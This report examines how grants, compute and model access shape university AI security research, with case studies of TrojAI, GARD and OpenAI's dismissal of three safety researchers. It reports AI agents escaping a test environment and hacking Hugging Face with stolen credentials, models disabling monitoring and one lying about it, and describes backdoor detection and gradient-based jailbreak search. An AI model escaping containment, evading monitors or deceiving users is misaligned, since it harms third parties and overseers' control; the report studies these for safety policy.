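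Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that states should not build such facilities because they would favour their own universities and bid against each other for scarce chips. NSF funding may reduce the bidding by covering part of the cost, but a hub that depends on a state government will still be under pressure to serve that state first. However, a regional hub may reach colleges that have never applied for time on a national machine.

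Britain's national AI computers are Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. European countries share supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body with the European Union that has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The operators of these computers do not appear to publish a figure for security research.

These shared computers all serve many sciences. In Canada, for example, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to allocate for a year on a system with more than 20,000 users. An A100 counts as four of these units, so dividing them equally would give each user about a quarter of an A100.

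### Nvidia's gift to British researchers

Nvidia's pledge to Britain, unlike the public machines, is entirely for security research. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, which Oxford and University College London lead.

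The price determines how much computing that buys. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientists, found that specialist providers charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100, while the largest cloud companies charged $7 to $11.

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours a year for $50 million | Groups that could run four H100s all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25 million | 713 |
| $3.50 | 14.3 million | 408 |
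| $7 | 7.1 million | 204 |
| $11 | 4.5 million | 130 |

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, could supply at most about 48 million chip-hours a year. At specialist prices, the gift is equivalent to 30 to 52 percent of that capacity, reserved for one subject. Nvidia will deliver it through British cloud companies that use its chips, which suggests that the lower prices are more realistic.

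The number of researchers may then limit what groups can do. Funding one researcher for each of 408 groups would cost nearly £37 million a year, at the £90,000 assumed earlier for a researcher and overhead. That is more than the Alignment Project awarded in total. Unless the government also increases its grants, much of the computing may go to groups that already have staff.

Donated computing time is also easier to stop than a public programme. NSF announced that Voltage Park gave NAIRR a million hours on H100 chips. By January 2026, however, NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as paused. British researchers will depend for five years on a company that profits when customers buy more AI chips.

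### What each level of model access makes possible

More computing lets researchers study larger open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will run these models on shared machines so that researchers can examine and change their internal activity remotely. According to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), it is meant for models with up to a trillion weights, which no ordinary university group could run. Researchers can't use it to study Claude or GPT in this way unless Anthropic or OpenAI provides the weights.

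For those models, the questions a researcher can answer depend on what the company allows:

| Access | What it adds | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Answers to any prompt | Does this attack work? |
| Grey-box | Probabilities of possible next words, or a version without some filters | How close did the model come to a harmful answer, and which safeguard stopped it? |
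| Fine-tuning through the company's service | Further training, without sight of the weights | Do the safeguards survive retraining? |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity | Why did the attack work, and does the model have hidden abilities? |
| Inside the company | Training data, internal tests and staff | What caused the problem during development, and did the company know? |

NAIRR already helps with public queries because Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to it. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests is for about $16,000 of OpenAI credits for a year, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attack with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would cost 1.25 cents, so the credits would pay for about 1.3 million attempts.

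Even that many attempts can miss an attack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why searching from outside is so inefficient. Suppose an attack works by adding 20 tokens to a harmful request, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible additions. Someone who can only send queries has to guess, look at the answer and guess again. With the weights, they can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and try the most promising changes first.

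Casper, Ezell and colleagues also argue that queries alone don't reliably explain why a model behaved as it did. If a model refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned not to reveal it. Fine-tuning can help distinguish the two, because a little retraining may remove the refusal but can't as easily add missing knowledge.

Companies worry that outsiders with white-box access would leak the weights. The paper argues that researchers can do their work without taking a copy. A company can keep the model on its own computers and let researchers run their tools on it through a controlled connection, or invite them to work on its premises under a legal agreement. Both options take up staff time, and a company with nothing to gain from the research has little reason to offer either.

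### Permission to attack a model

To an AI company, a researcher who sends many harmful prompts looks much like a criminal, and the company may treat both the same way. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that safety research requires. A company can close a researcher's account in the middle of a study or threaten to sue. Some researchers avoid certain questions as a result.

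Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to design because criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could check applicants. Universities could do this for their own staff.

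The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to this proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not misusing people's data, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused.

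This improves on the situation in 2024, but it protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted. A doctoral student who finds an attack using an ordinary account is still bound by the ordinary terms. The code is also voluntary, although companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

Companies also invite attacks by offering rewards. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would defeat its model's safeguards across many subjects. Such a programme gives researchers permission to attack a company's model, but the company decides what they may test and will pay for flaws it wants to fix.

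### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Professional model evaluation organisations have received the deepest access so far. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

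OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works on subjects agreed in advance. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. They can refuse a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to stay may find it hard to do so.

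Neither company named a university, and no university group appears to have comparable access. Part of the reason may be that an embedded evaluator has to be available full-time, keep secrets and work to the company's release dates, while a doctoral student has to publish a thesis and a professor has to teach. Universities also have many more people coming and going, which makes leaks harder to prevent.

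Academics can also get access by working for companies part-time, and some who do may see as much as METR does. But they are employees, so the company can decide what they publish.

Universities could lose influence if this continues. The evaluators inside a company will learn which problems matter in frontier models, and academics will have to rely on what the evaluators can report. A university could reduce the disadvantage by lending staff to one of these organisations for a year, much as economists spend time at central banks.

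### AI Forge's promise

AI Forge is the programme most likely to give American universities both shared computers and access to company models. DARPA promised in its research guide to give them "access to frontier-scale compute and models". The programme had apparently funded no projects by late November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether DARPA will keep that promise.

The promised access could also mean either credits for querying a model or access to its internals. A team that studies why agents fail after many steps can work with ordinary queries and a large supply of credits. But the programme's first interpretability challenge, showing which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, requires access to the internals. So does its first control challenge, for which the programme suggests changing how a model represents information so that it recognises its own uncertainty and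 asks for help. If the frontier companies in the programme offer only credits, teams will have to do this work on open-weight models and hope that the results carry over to the companies' models.

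## Does public money keep university research independent?

Public money protects academics from one kind of pressure. An AI company can't fire a professor on a government grant for publishing a flaw in its product. But the company may help pay for the grant programme, employ the professor part-time or control access to the model the professor studies. Governments also have their own aims, and in 2025 the United States cancelled grants that no longer matched its priorities.

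### Who is free to publish a flaw

Bagchi considers this freedom the most important reason to do AI security research at universities. In Communications of the ACM, he writes that companies often forbid their staff to look for security flaws in products that make money, while academics build their reputations by finding such flaws and suggesting fixes. His examples are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025. But Carlini went to Anthropic, so his case is better evidence of differences between companies than of an advantage for universities.

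The protection is also uneven within a university. A professor with a permanent post has little to fear from an angry company, but doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on short contracts run most of the experiments. Most new computing PhDs go into industry, and a student whose research embarrasses a frontier company may need to apply for a job there two years later. The research could help the application, since companies hire people who are good at breaking systems, but the student can't be sure it will.

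Academic independence requires more than job security. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) define academic authority as the capacity to produce and check knowledge independently of political or commercial power. They trace it to shared practices such as peer review and openness about methods, which work only if outside interests do not interfere. By that standard, an academic who can publish any findings but must study questions chosen by a sponsor is only partly independent.

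### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the investigation.

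On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, had been arguing inside the company against such designs, because people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

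The researchers have each given an account of the reason they heard:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access and opened a sensitive message by mistake |

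All three deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement in full. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.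 OpenAI has not published the details, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI punished dissent in 2026 or acted on a real breach. Korbak had written on social media that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, which fits the company's claim that it tolerates criticism. But Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI gave them a reason connected with outside safety groups. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

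The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected the dismissals to discourage other employees from speaking, whatever had happened. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI asking it to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

The case partly supports Bagchi. A professor could have discussed the Hugging Face attack with METR every day without breaking any company's rules. But the professor would have had much less to say, because only OpenAI's staff and the people it gave access to had seen the agents' records.

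### Bad news that companies publish themselves

Company researchers do publish findings that make their employers look bad. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it has also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during tasks, and in one of them the model reportedly lied to the user about it. Anthropic has published a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that warned companies not to lose the ability to read models' reasoning, and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

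Bagchi's picture of muzzled company staff is therefore too simple, but companies do control what they disclose and when. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took far too long to tell his government about an agent that had got into a health statistics site in June. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its own servers and could have announced it if OpenAI had not. In Fortune (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

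Outside research is therefore most valuable on problems that a company could keep quiet, which are also the hardest for outsiders to study.

### Company money in public programmes

OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the Alignment Project's 60 grants at the average size, and other companies, including Microsoft, also contributed. A company can influence such a programme without interfering with any grant. Officials who hope for another contribution next year may avoid a topic that would annoy the donor, and applicants who notice this may never propose it.

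There is no public evidence that donors have influenced which projects the Alignment Project funds. DSIT's list of advisory board members includes a Google DeepMind scientist but nobody identified as an employee of OpenAI or Microsoft. One member, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the list gives only his academic post at Carnegie Mellon. The announcement describes no rule against donors, or people with ties to them, helping to choose projects. AISI could easily publish such a rule.

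OpenAI says it funds outside research because the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. Mia Glaese, the vice president who made that argument in February, was also responsible for safety when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says she wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Both positions are reasonable for a company, and together they show that OpenAI finds it easiest to support independent research that tries new ideas without needing to see inside the company.

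Companies have a larger role in AI Forge. Eight of them attended the workshop that settled its first research challenges. When DARPA launched the programme, it said a forum of universities, industry and government would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. The website lists 13 government sponsors and no companies. It also doesn't name the members of the Governing Council that picks the winners, so the companies' part in those decisions is unclear.

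DARPA tells frontier companies that by joining they can gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Verification here means the tools and tests that show whether a system is safe to use. Companies know a great deal about how such tests fail, but they also have an interest in tests their own products will pass. A university team that builds a test with their advice may not notice which hard cases are missing.

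Universities gave up some control before the competition began. In its request for information, DARPA said it would show their responses to forum members, including representatives of frontier companies once they joined. It also told universities not to respond if they could not accept a shared framework for intellectual property. The later rules call for permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0.

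Open-source licences partly protect independence. Once a team has released a testing tool, no company can suppress it by buying it, and any rival can check it. But a university can't use the tool to bargain for access or money, because companies already have it for free.

DARPA responds to worries about company influence by saying that neither companies nor universities can do this research alone. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, points out that companies have the largest models and computers, while universities do the deep research and train the people. Bagchi agrees that cooperation matters, since a repair helps nobody until a company puts it in a product. This is a good argument for asking companies which problems are real, but it doesn't require giving them a vote on who gets the money.

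Donors usually protect research independence by paying into a fund and letting someone else choose the projects. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund did this, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes how an independent administrator, Meridian, ran the fund. But when Meridian closed, the remaining money passed to the Forum, the companies' own industry body. A safeguard that depends on one small organisation ends if that organisation closes. A government institute such as AISI ought to provide a more durable safeguard.

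### Professors with a second employer

Bagchi says that many academics in popular areas of AI also work part-time for companies, and acknowledges that they are often not free to discuss weaknesses in those companies' products. A professor who spends a day a week at Google can still attack OpenAI's models, but readers will find it harder to judge what the professor chose not to examine.

In March 2025, Yann LeCun, then both a professor at New York University and Meta's chief scientist, wrote that the United States seemed "set on destroying its public research funding system" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*). His job at Meta did not stop him from criticising the government. It is harder to observe whether such jobs stop people from criticising the company, because there is no record of the papers they chose not to write.

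Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found that at four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists. Newer figures from Hao and colleagues cover papers on large AI models. They imply that at least 14 percent of the papers with an identifiable type of funder credited both a government and a company. It makes little sense to classify those papers as either publicly or privately funded.

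Evidence that industry ties change results comes mainly from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a drug's manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The parallel with AI security is imperfect because many attacks on models are easy to repeat, so a researcher who falsely reported that a defence worked would risk quick exposure. A biased choice of topic or test is more likely to go unnoticed.

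Company credits for computing or model use create a weaker tie than a salary, but more researchers receive them. A group with $16,000 of credits may need the company to renew them next year. A funder can reduce this dependence by giving researchers money for computing that they can buy wherever they like. The £1 million grant described earlier set aside £300,000 for this.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard for all these ties. Bagchi thanks an Nvidia employee for comments on a draft of the essay, so readers can decide whether that matters. But only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected could be matched to a type of funder, so readers of the rest lack that information. Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. For decisions such as choosing grants or judging whether a model is safe, funders can exclude people who work for a company with a stake in the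 result.

### What the government wants

A government grant can replace dependence on a company with dependence on officials. AI Forge exists to serve national security, and its research guide begins with the use of AI in "warfighting functions". Much of the research it describes would also help civilians, such as ways to find out why an agent failed. But the guide sometimes assumes the answer to a question that independent researchers might want to examine. One of the first 15 challenges concerned systems that keep learning while in use, which an attacker can corrupt by feeding them bad data. The guide "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A team could apply for money to make such systems safer, but it would have struggled to get funding to investigate whether the armed forces should use them at all.

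This is normal for a defence agency, and DARPA states its aims openly. The danger would be greater if DARPA became the field's main funder. Its partner, the NSF, is a civilian agency with broader goals, but The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports that the NSF has signed a general agreement with the defence department to work together on AI Forge and other projects.

Political direction can also change with a government. In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a wider move away from safety under President Trump. But the group's subjects changed less than its name, since it still has teams for risks and impacts, bias in generative tools, and chemical and biological security.

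The order to call AI "super intelligence" is a more trivial case, but it shows how fast agencies can comply. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents and recordings to show NASA's leaders hurrying staff to change the agency's language and digital systems. Applicants who notice these signals will probably adopt the new term, but it is unclear whether they will also change their research.

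In April 2025, NSF announced that it had terminated awards that did not match its priorities, including work on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. It went on to cancel more than 1,000 grants. A federal court later ordered the agency to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. Strauss and colleagues found that universities publish far more than companies do on some subjects, including misinformation. Companies are unlikely to take over research on these subjects if the government stops funding it.

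These cancellations matter even to researchers who kept their grants. The New York University professor Kyunghyun Cho told Goldman that universities sometimes pay only 5 to 10 percent of a researcher's salary and that grants, mostly federal, cover the rest. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps their job but may have to dismiss their team. Some researchers probably choose safer topics as a result. Even without any threat of cancellation, researchers who spoke to the Paris Peace Forum had already altered their projects to suit the available funding.

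Peer review offers some protection, because outside experts can defend a good proposal on an unfashionable subject. NSF has weakened this protection by requiring fewer outside reviewers, which gives its staff more discretion. Awards that an agency can't cancel midway for political reasons would help more, as would having several funders. A British or Canadian grant doesn't depend on who runs the White House, although some programmes, such as AI Forge, are open only to researchers in one country.

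### Staying on good terms with a company

A researcher who needs a company's permission to study its model has a reason to soften any criticism, even if the company never makes a threat, because it can give access to someone else next time. A group that specializes in one company's models could lose several years' work if it lost access.

The best recent test of this involves nonprofits, and its results are mixed. METR depended on OpenAI for the records of the Hugging Face attack, and the inquiry was limited. Korbak says he complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. METR still published a report that alarmed much of the field, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since invited it inside. So an evaluator can publish damaging findings without losing access, at least when it is well known and the public is watching. A small university group has less protection.

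There are also signs of restraint. After a later pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside OpenAI, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, even though Korbak said they concerned his contact with METR. It may have had good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality, so its silence alone is weak evidence of fear.

Company staff may be more cautious than the evaluators. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, and even an evaluator who can read every document may need someone to explain which ones matter. Anthropic has spared its staff some guesswork by telling them to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. But the researchers at OpenAI were worried about the design of a model, so the exception covers one of the subjects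 on which outside advice would be most useful.

Guaranteed publication rights solve part of the problem. The European code of practice, for example, limits how long a company can normally delay publication. A stronger version would also require reports to show where the company had removed something, and would let evaluators keep their access for a fixed term, whatever they found. Academics can partly protect themselves by repeating an experiment on an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because no company can take that copy back.

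### Is philanthropy more independent?

The two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack were nonprofits, not publicly funded university groups. Their work is good evidence that independent research can be done without public money. A foundation doesn't sell AI products or face elections, and it can support a subject that the government has abandoned.

Foundations also have preferences about what to fund, and outsiders cannot vote to change them. Some of their money comes from the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy created Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers. Such donors may well be sincere, but a field that relied on a few of them would have to follow their views about which risks matter.

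Mixing funders protects independence only if the funders want different things. Four AI companies in one fund may disagree about a lot, but none of them would gain from research that made a case for strict liability. A company, a foundation and a government are less likely to overlook the same questions. NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems combined public money with a foundation's, and NSF reviewed the proposals itself. A company that wanted to support independent work could contribute on the same terms.

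## What evidence is there that research grants make AI systems safer?

Research grants lead to some extra papers, and a few public programmes in AI security have produced tools that other people use. There is much less evidence that grants have changed the AI products people rely on, and almost none that they have reduced harm. For a grant to prevent harm, a researcher has to find a defence, someone has to turn it into working software, a developer has to install it, and it has to stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

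| Outcome | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and trained people | Publications, citations and later jobs, set against those of similar researchers without the grant | Good studies in medicine, hardly any in AI security |
| Tools that others use | The organisations outside the project that run the tool | Traceable for a few programmes |
| Changes in deployed systems | What a developer altered because of the research, and whether the product became harder to attack | Very little |
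| Less harm | Incidents and losses, set against what would have happened without the research | Almost none |

Harm is hard to measure because nobody records most failed attacks. The total can also mislead. If more criminals started using AI, the FBI's count of AI-related fraud could rise even in a year when a new defence stopped thousands of scams.

### What happens when medical researchers win or lose a grant

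Grant winners usually publish more than unsuccessful applicants, but they were often better researchers to begin with. Economists try to remove this difference by comparing applicants just above a funder's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are nearly the same apart from luck, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications made between 1980 and 2000 for standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Jacob and Lefgren attribute this to the fact that researchers who fail to win an NIH grant often find money elsewhere. Their result therefore shows the effect of one funder's decision,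 which is smaller than the effect of research funding as a whole.

Grants can also help people who never applied for them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in patents held by drug and biotechnology companies, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Their method relies on chance in how the NIH allocates money. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute then funds the ones assigned to it in order of rank until its budget runs out. Suppose ten applications in one research area fall very close to the cutoff. By chance, about five should get money. If seven do, the area has received two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with its scientific promise.

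Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents. Half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the NIH had meant to fund. The estimate counts all company patents in related areas, including those that cite no NIH research, so it accounts for company work that public money displaced, and the net effect in this industry was still positive.

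Babina, He and colleagues studied the effects of funding cuts in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), using data on about 18,000 people who worked on grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. When federal funding for a narrow field suddenly fell by at least 40 percent, people working in that field published about 15 percent less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 percent of the average chance.

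Researchers who lost public funding became roughly twice as likely to be an inventor on a patent, though the extra patents were cited less. Babina and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards company money, which replaced part of the lost funding and usually came with contracts over who owned the results. Of the patents that went to companies, more than 40 percent went to the company funding the research. For AI security, this finding about ownership is probably the most useful from the three studies, because a defence protects more people if every developer can use it.

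More funding doesn't necessarily lead to better papers. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, another study of NIH funding, found that laboratories with more money published more, but the average influence of their papers hardly changed. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners of early career awards with similar unsuccessful applicants and found no significant difference in publications or citations, although the winners later attracted considerably more research income. An award that mainly helps early career researchers win more funding could still be valuable in a field with few specialists if it keeps them at universities.

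These results may not carry over to AI. Drug companies depend on patents, whereas a defence for a language model is more likely to be shared as free code. Babina and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, a medical database that misses most AI conference papers. Unsuccessful applicants in AI security may also have fewer other funders than medical researchers do, in which case each grant would make more difference than Jacob and Lefgren found. Or companies may fund them instead. The US government expected companies to do this when it cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, partly because corporate funding had grown.

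### GARD: who uses the tools?

DARPA (2019) announced its programme on robustness against deception, GARD, because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. It wanted defences that would stop whole categories of them. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's page, lists what researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies left for others:

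- Armory, a testbed for measuring how well a defence holds up.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing attacks that use printed patches.
- Google's teaching materials on common approaches to defence.

The clearest adopter is another part of the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which helps the armed forces adopt AI. In March 2024 a DARPA official said the agency had given the office some of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), include Armory and IBM's toolbox among the office's means of testing AI.

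Armory and IBM's toolbox needed more work before the Pentagon could use them widely. Engineers at Two Six Technologies copied Armory in 2023 for JATIC, the Pentagon's programme for AI testing tools, and the copy then diverged radically from the original (*Armory open-source strategy*). IBM worked with the same programme to make a defence version of its toolbox, for uses such as drones and surveillance (*Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*).

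GARD produced tools that an outside office adopted, which most research grants do not. But a testing tool makes a deployed system safer only if somebody uses it to find a weakness and then fixes that weakness. Neither DARPA nor the AI office seems to have published an example of a military system that improved in this way.

IBM's toolbox would have existed without GARD. IBM released it on 17 April 2018 (The Next Web, *IBM’s new AI toolbox puts your deep learning network to the test*, 2018), ten months before DARPA announced the programme. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said of the toolbox that the programme "made it better" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). Armory is a stronger case for public money, since Two Six Technologies began it in 2019 and developed it within GARD. Neither tool is much evidence about university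 grants, because companies built both.

### TrojAI: a blind test of defences

Universities had a larger part in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a vision system might recognise stop signs correctly except when one has a yellow sticky note on it. The programme was for buyers who receive a finished model and can't inspect how its developer trained it.

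*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how testers trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. Research teams practised on some of the models, then sent their detection software to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. NIST's tests are much better evidence of whether a defence works than a team's tests of its own software.

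Two approaches to detecting trojans did well. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights and worked best on small models. The other searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs more computing but scaled better to larger models. Researchers at Purdue, the University of Massachusetts and Indiana University helped develop it. Both approaches have serious limits. A detector for image models often failed on language models, and nobody found a way to remove a trojan with certainty. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge and say the traditional methods need too much computing to use on them.

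The programme's effect on research is well documented. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reports that TrojAI's teams produced more than 150 publications, and that the Alan Turing Institute in London, which was not part of the programme, used TrojAI's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. Reese, the programme's manager, told the magazine he hoped the methods would lead to something like antivirus software for AI. In the final report's chapter on commercial and governmental impact, Reese and colleagues name no organisation that uses the detectors on real products.

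Academics had already published ways to reconstruct triggers before the programme started in 2020, so some of the 150 papers would probably have appeared anyway. But the thousands of labelled models and the neutral test were expensive and helped every team equally, so they are a clear case of the public-good problem.

There is less evidence about the newer grants. The Alignment Project's first awards are only about nine months old. NSF's first projects on safe learning-enabled systems have had time to publish, but neither NSF nor AISI appears to have released an evaluation linking its grants to a change in a deployed product.

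### Grants take longer than new models

Academic research is slow partly because funding takes a long time to arrive. The first three dates for TrojAI come from IARPA's *TrojAI* and the final report. DSIT announced the Alignment Project's awards.

| Programme | Call or announcement | First awards or start of work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | May 2019, with proposals due in July | 2020 | At least 8 months |
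| Alignment Project | Summer 2025 | February 2026 | About 6 to 9 months |
| AI Forge | June 2026 | None announced by late November 2026 | Nearly 6 months so far |

Companies now release new models so quickly that a team applying for a grant to study the best available model could easily find it out of date before the money came. Saarinen was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and by 1 September OpenAI had a newer model, Astra.

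The delay continues after the award. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI could not begin work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The programme's first test set of such models dates from April 2024, 14 months later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and Google Gemini. An AI Forge team that waits six months for its award and then works for 12 will finish 18 months after the call. At the growth rate estimated in early 2026, models would by then complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as those they could complete at the time of the call.

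How much the speed of funding matters depends on the research. An attack on one model may stop working when the company updates the model, so a study of that attack needs funding quickly. A proof about what filters can't do, or a method for testing defences on hidden models, can stay useful for many years, so there is little reason to rush such work to keep up with a release schedule.

Short projects also affect who does the research. A one-year award lets the funder drop a poor idea early, but a doctoral student needs support for about five years. A professor who has to combine annual awards to provide that support may choose projects sure to produce something before the next deadline. Babina and colleagues found that federal cuts affected only researchers who had no recent award, presumably because the others still had money to spend. Longer grants should therefore protect teams from sudden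 changes in policy.

TrojAI supported research teams over several years while setting them a series of short tasks. Between 2020 and 2024, its testers produced 27 sets of models, which began with images and later covered text, games and cybersecurity. However, teams spent much of their effort tuning their detectors to each round, and some of the early detectors worked poorly elsewhere. A funder could still copy the basic idea by funding researchers for four or five years and revising the problems every six months.

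### Could safety research make things worse?

A grant for safety research can end up improving AI's general abilities, as work on training models with people's ratings did. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety tests, more capable models scored better. A company could therefore raise its "safety" score by making its next model larger, and present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

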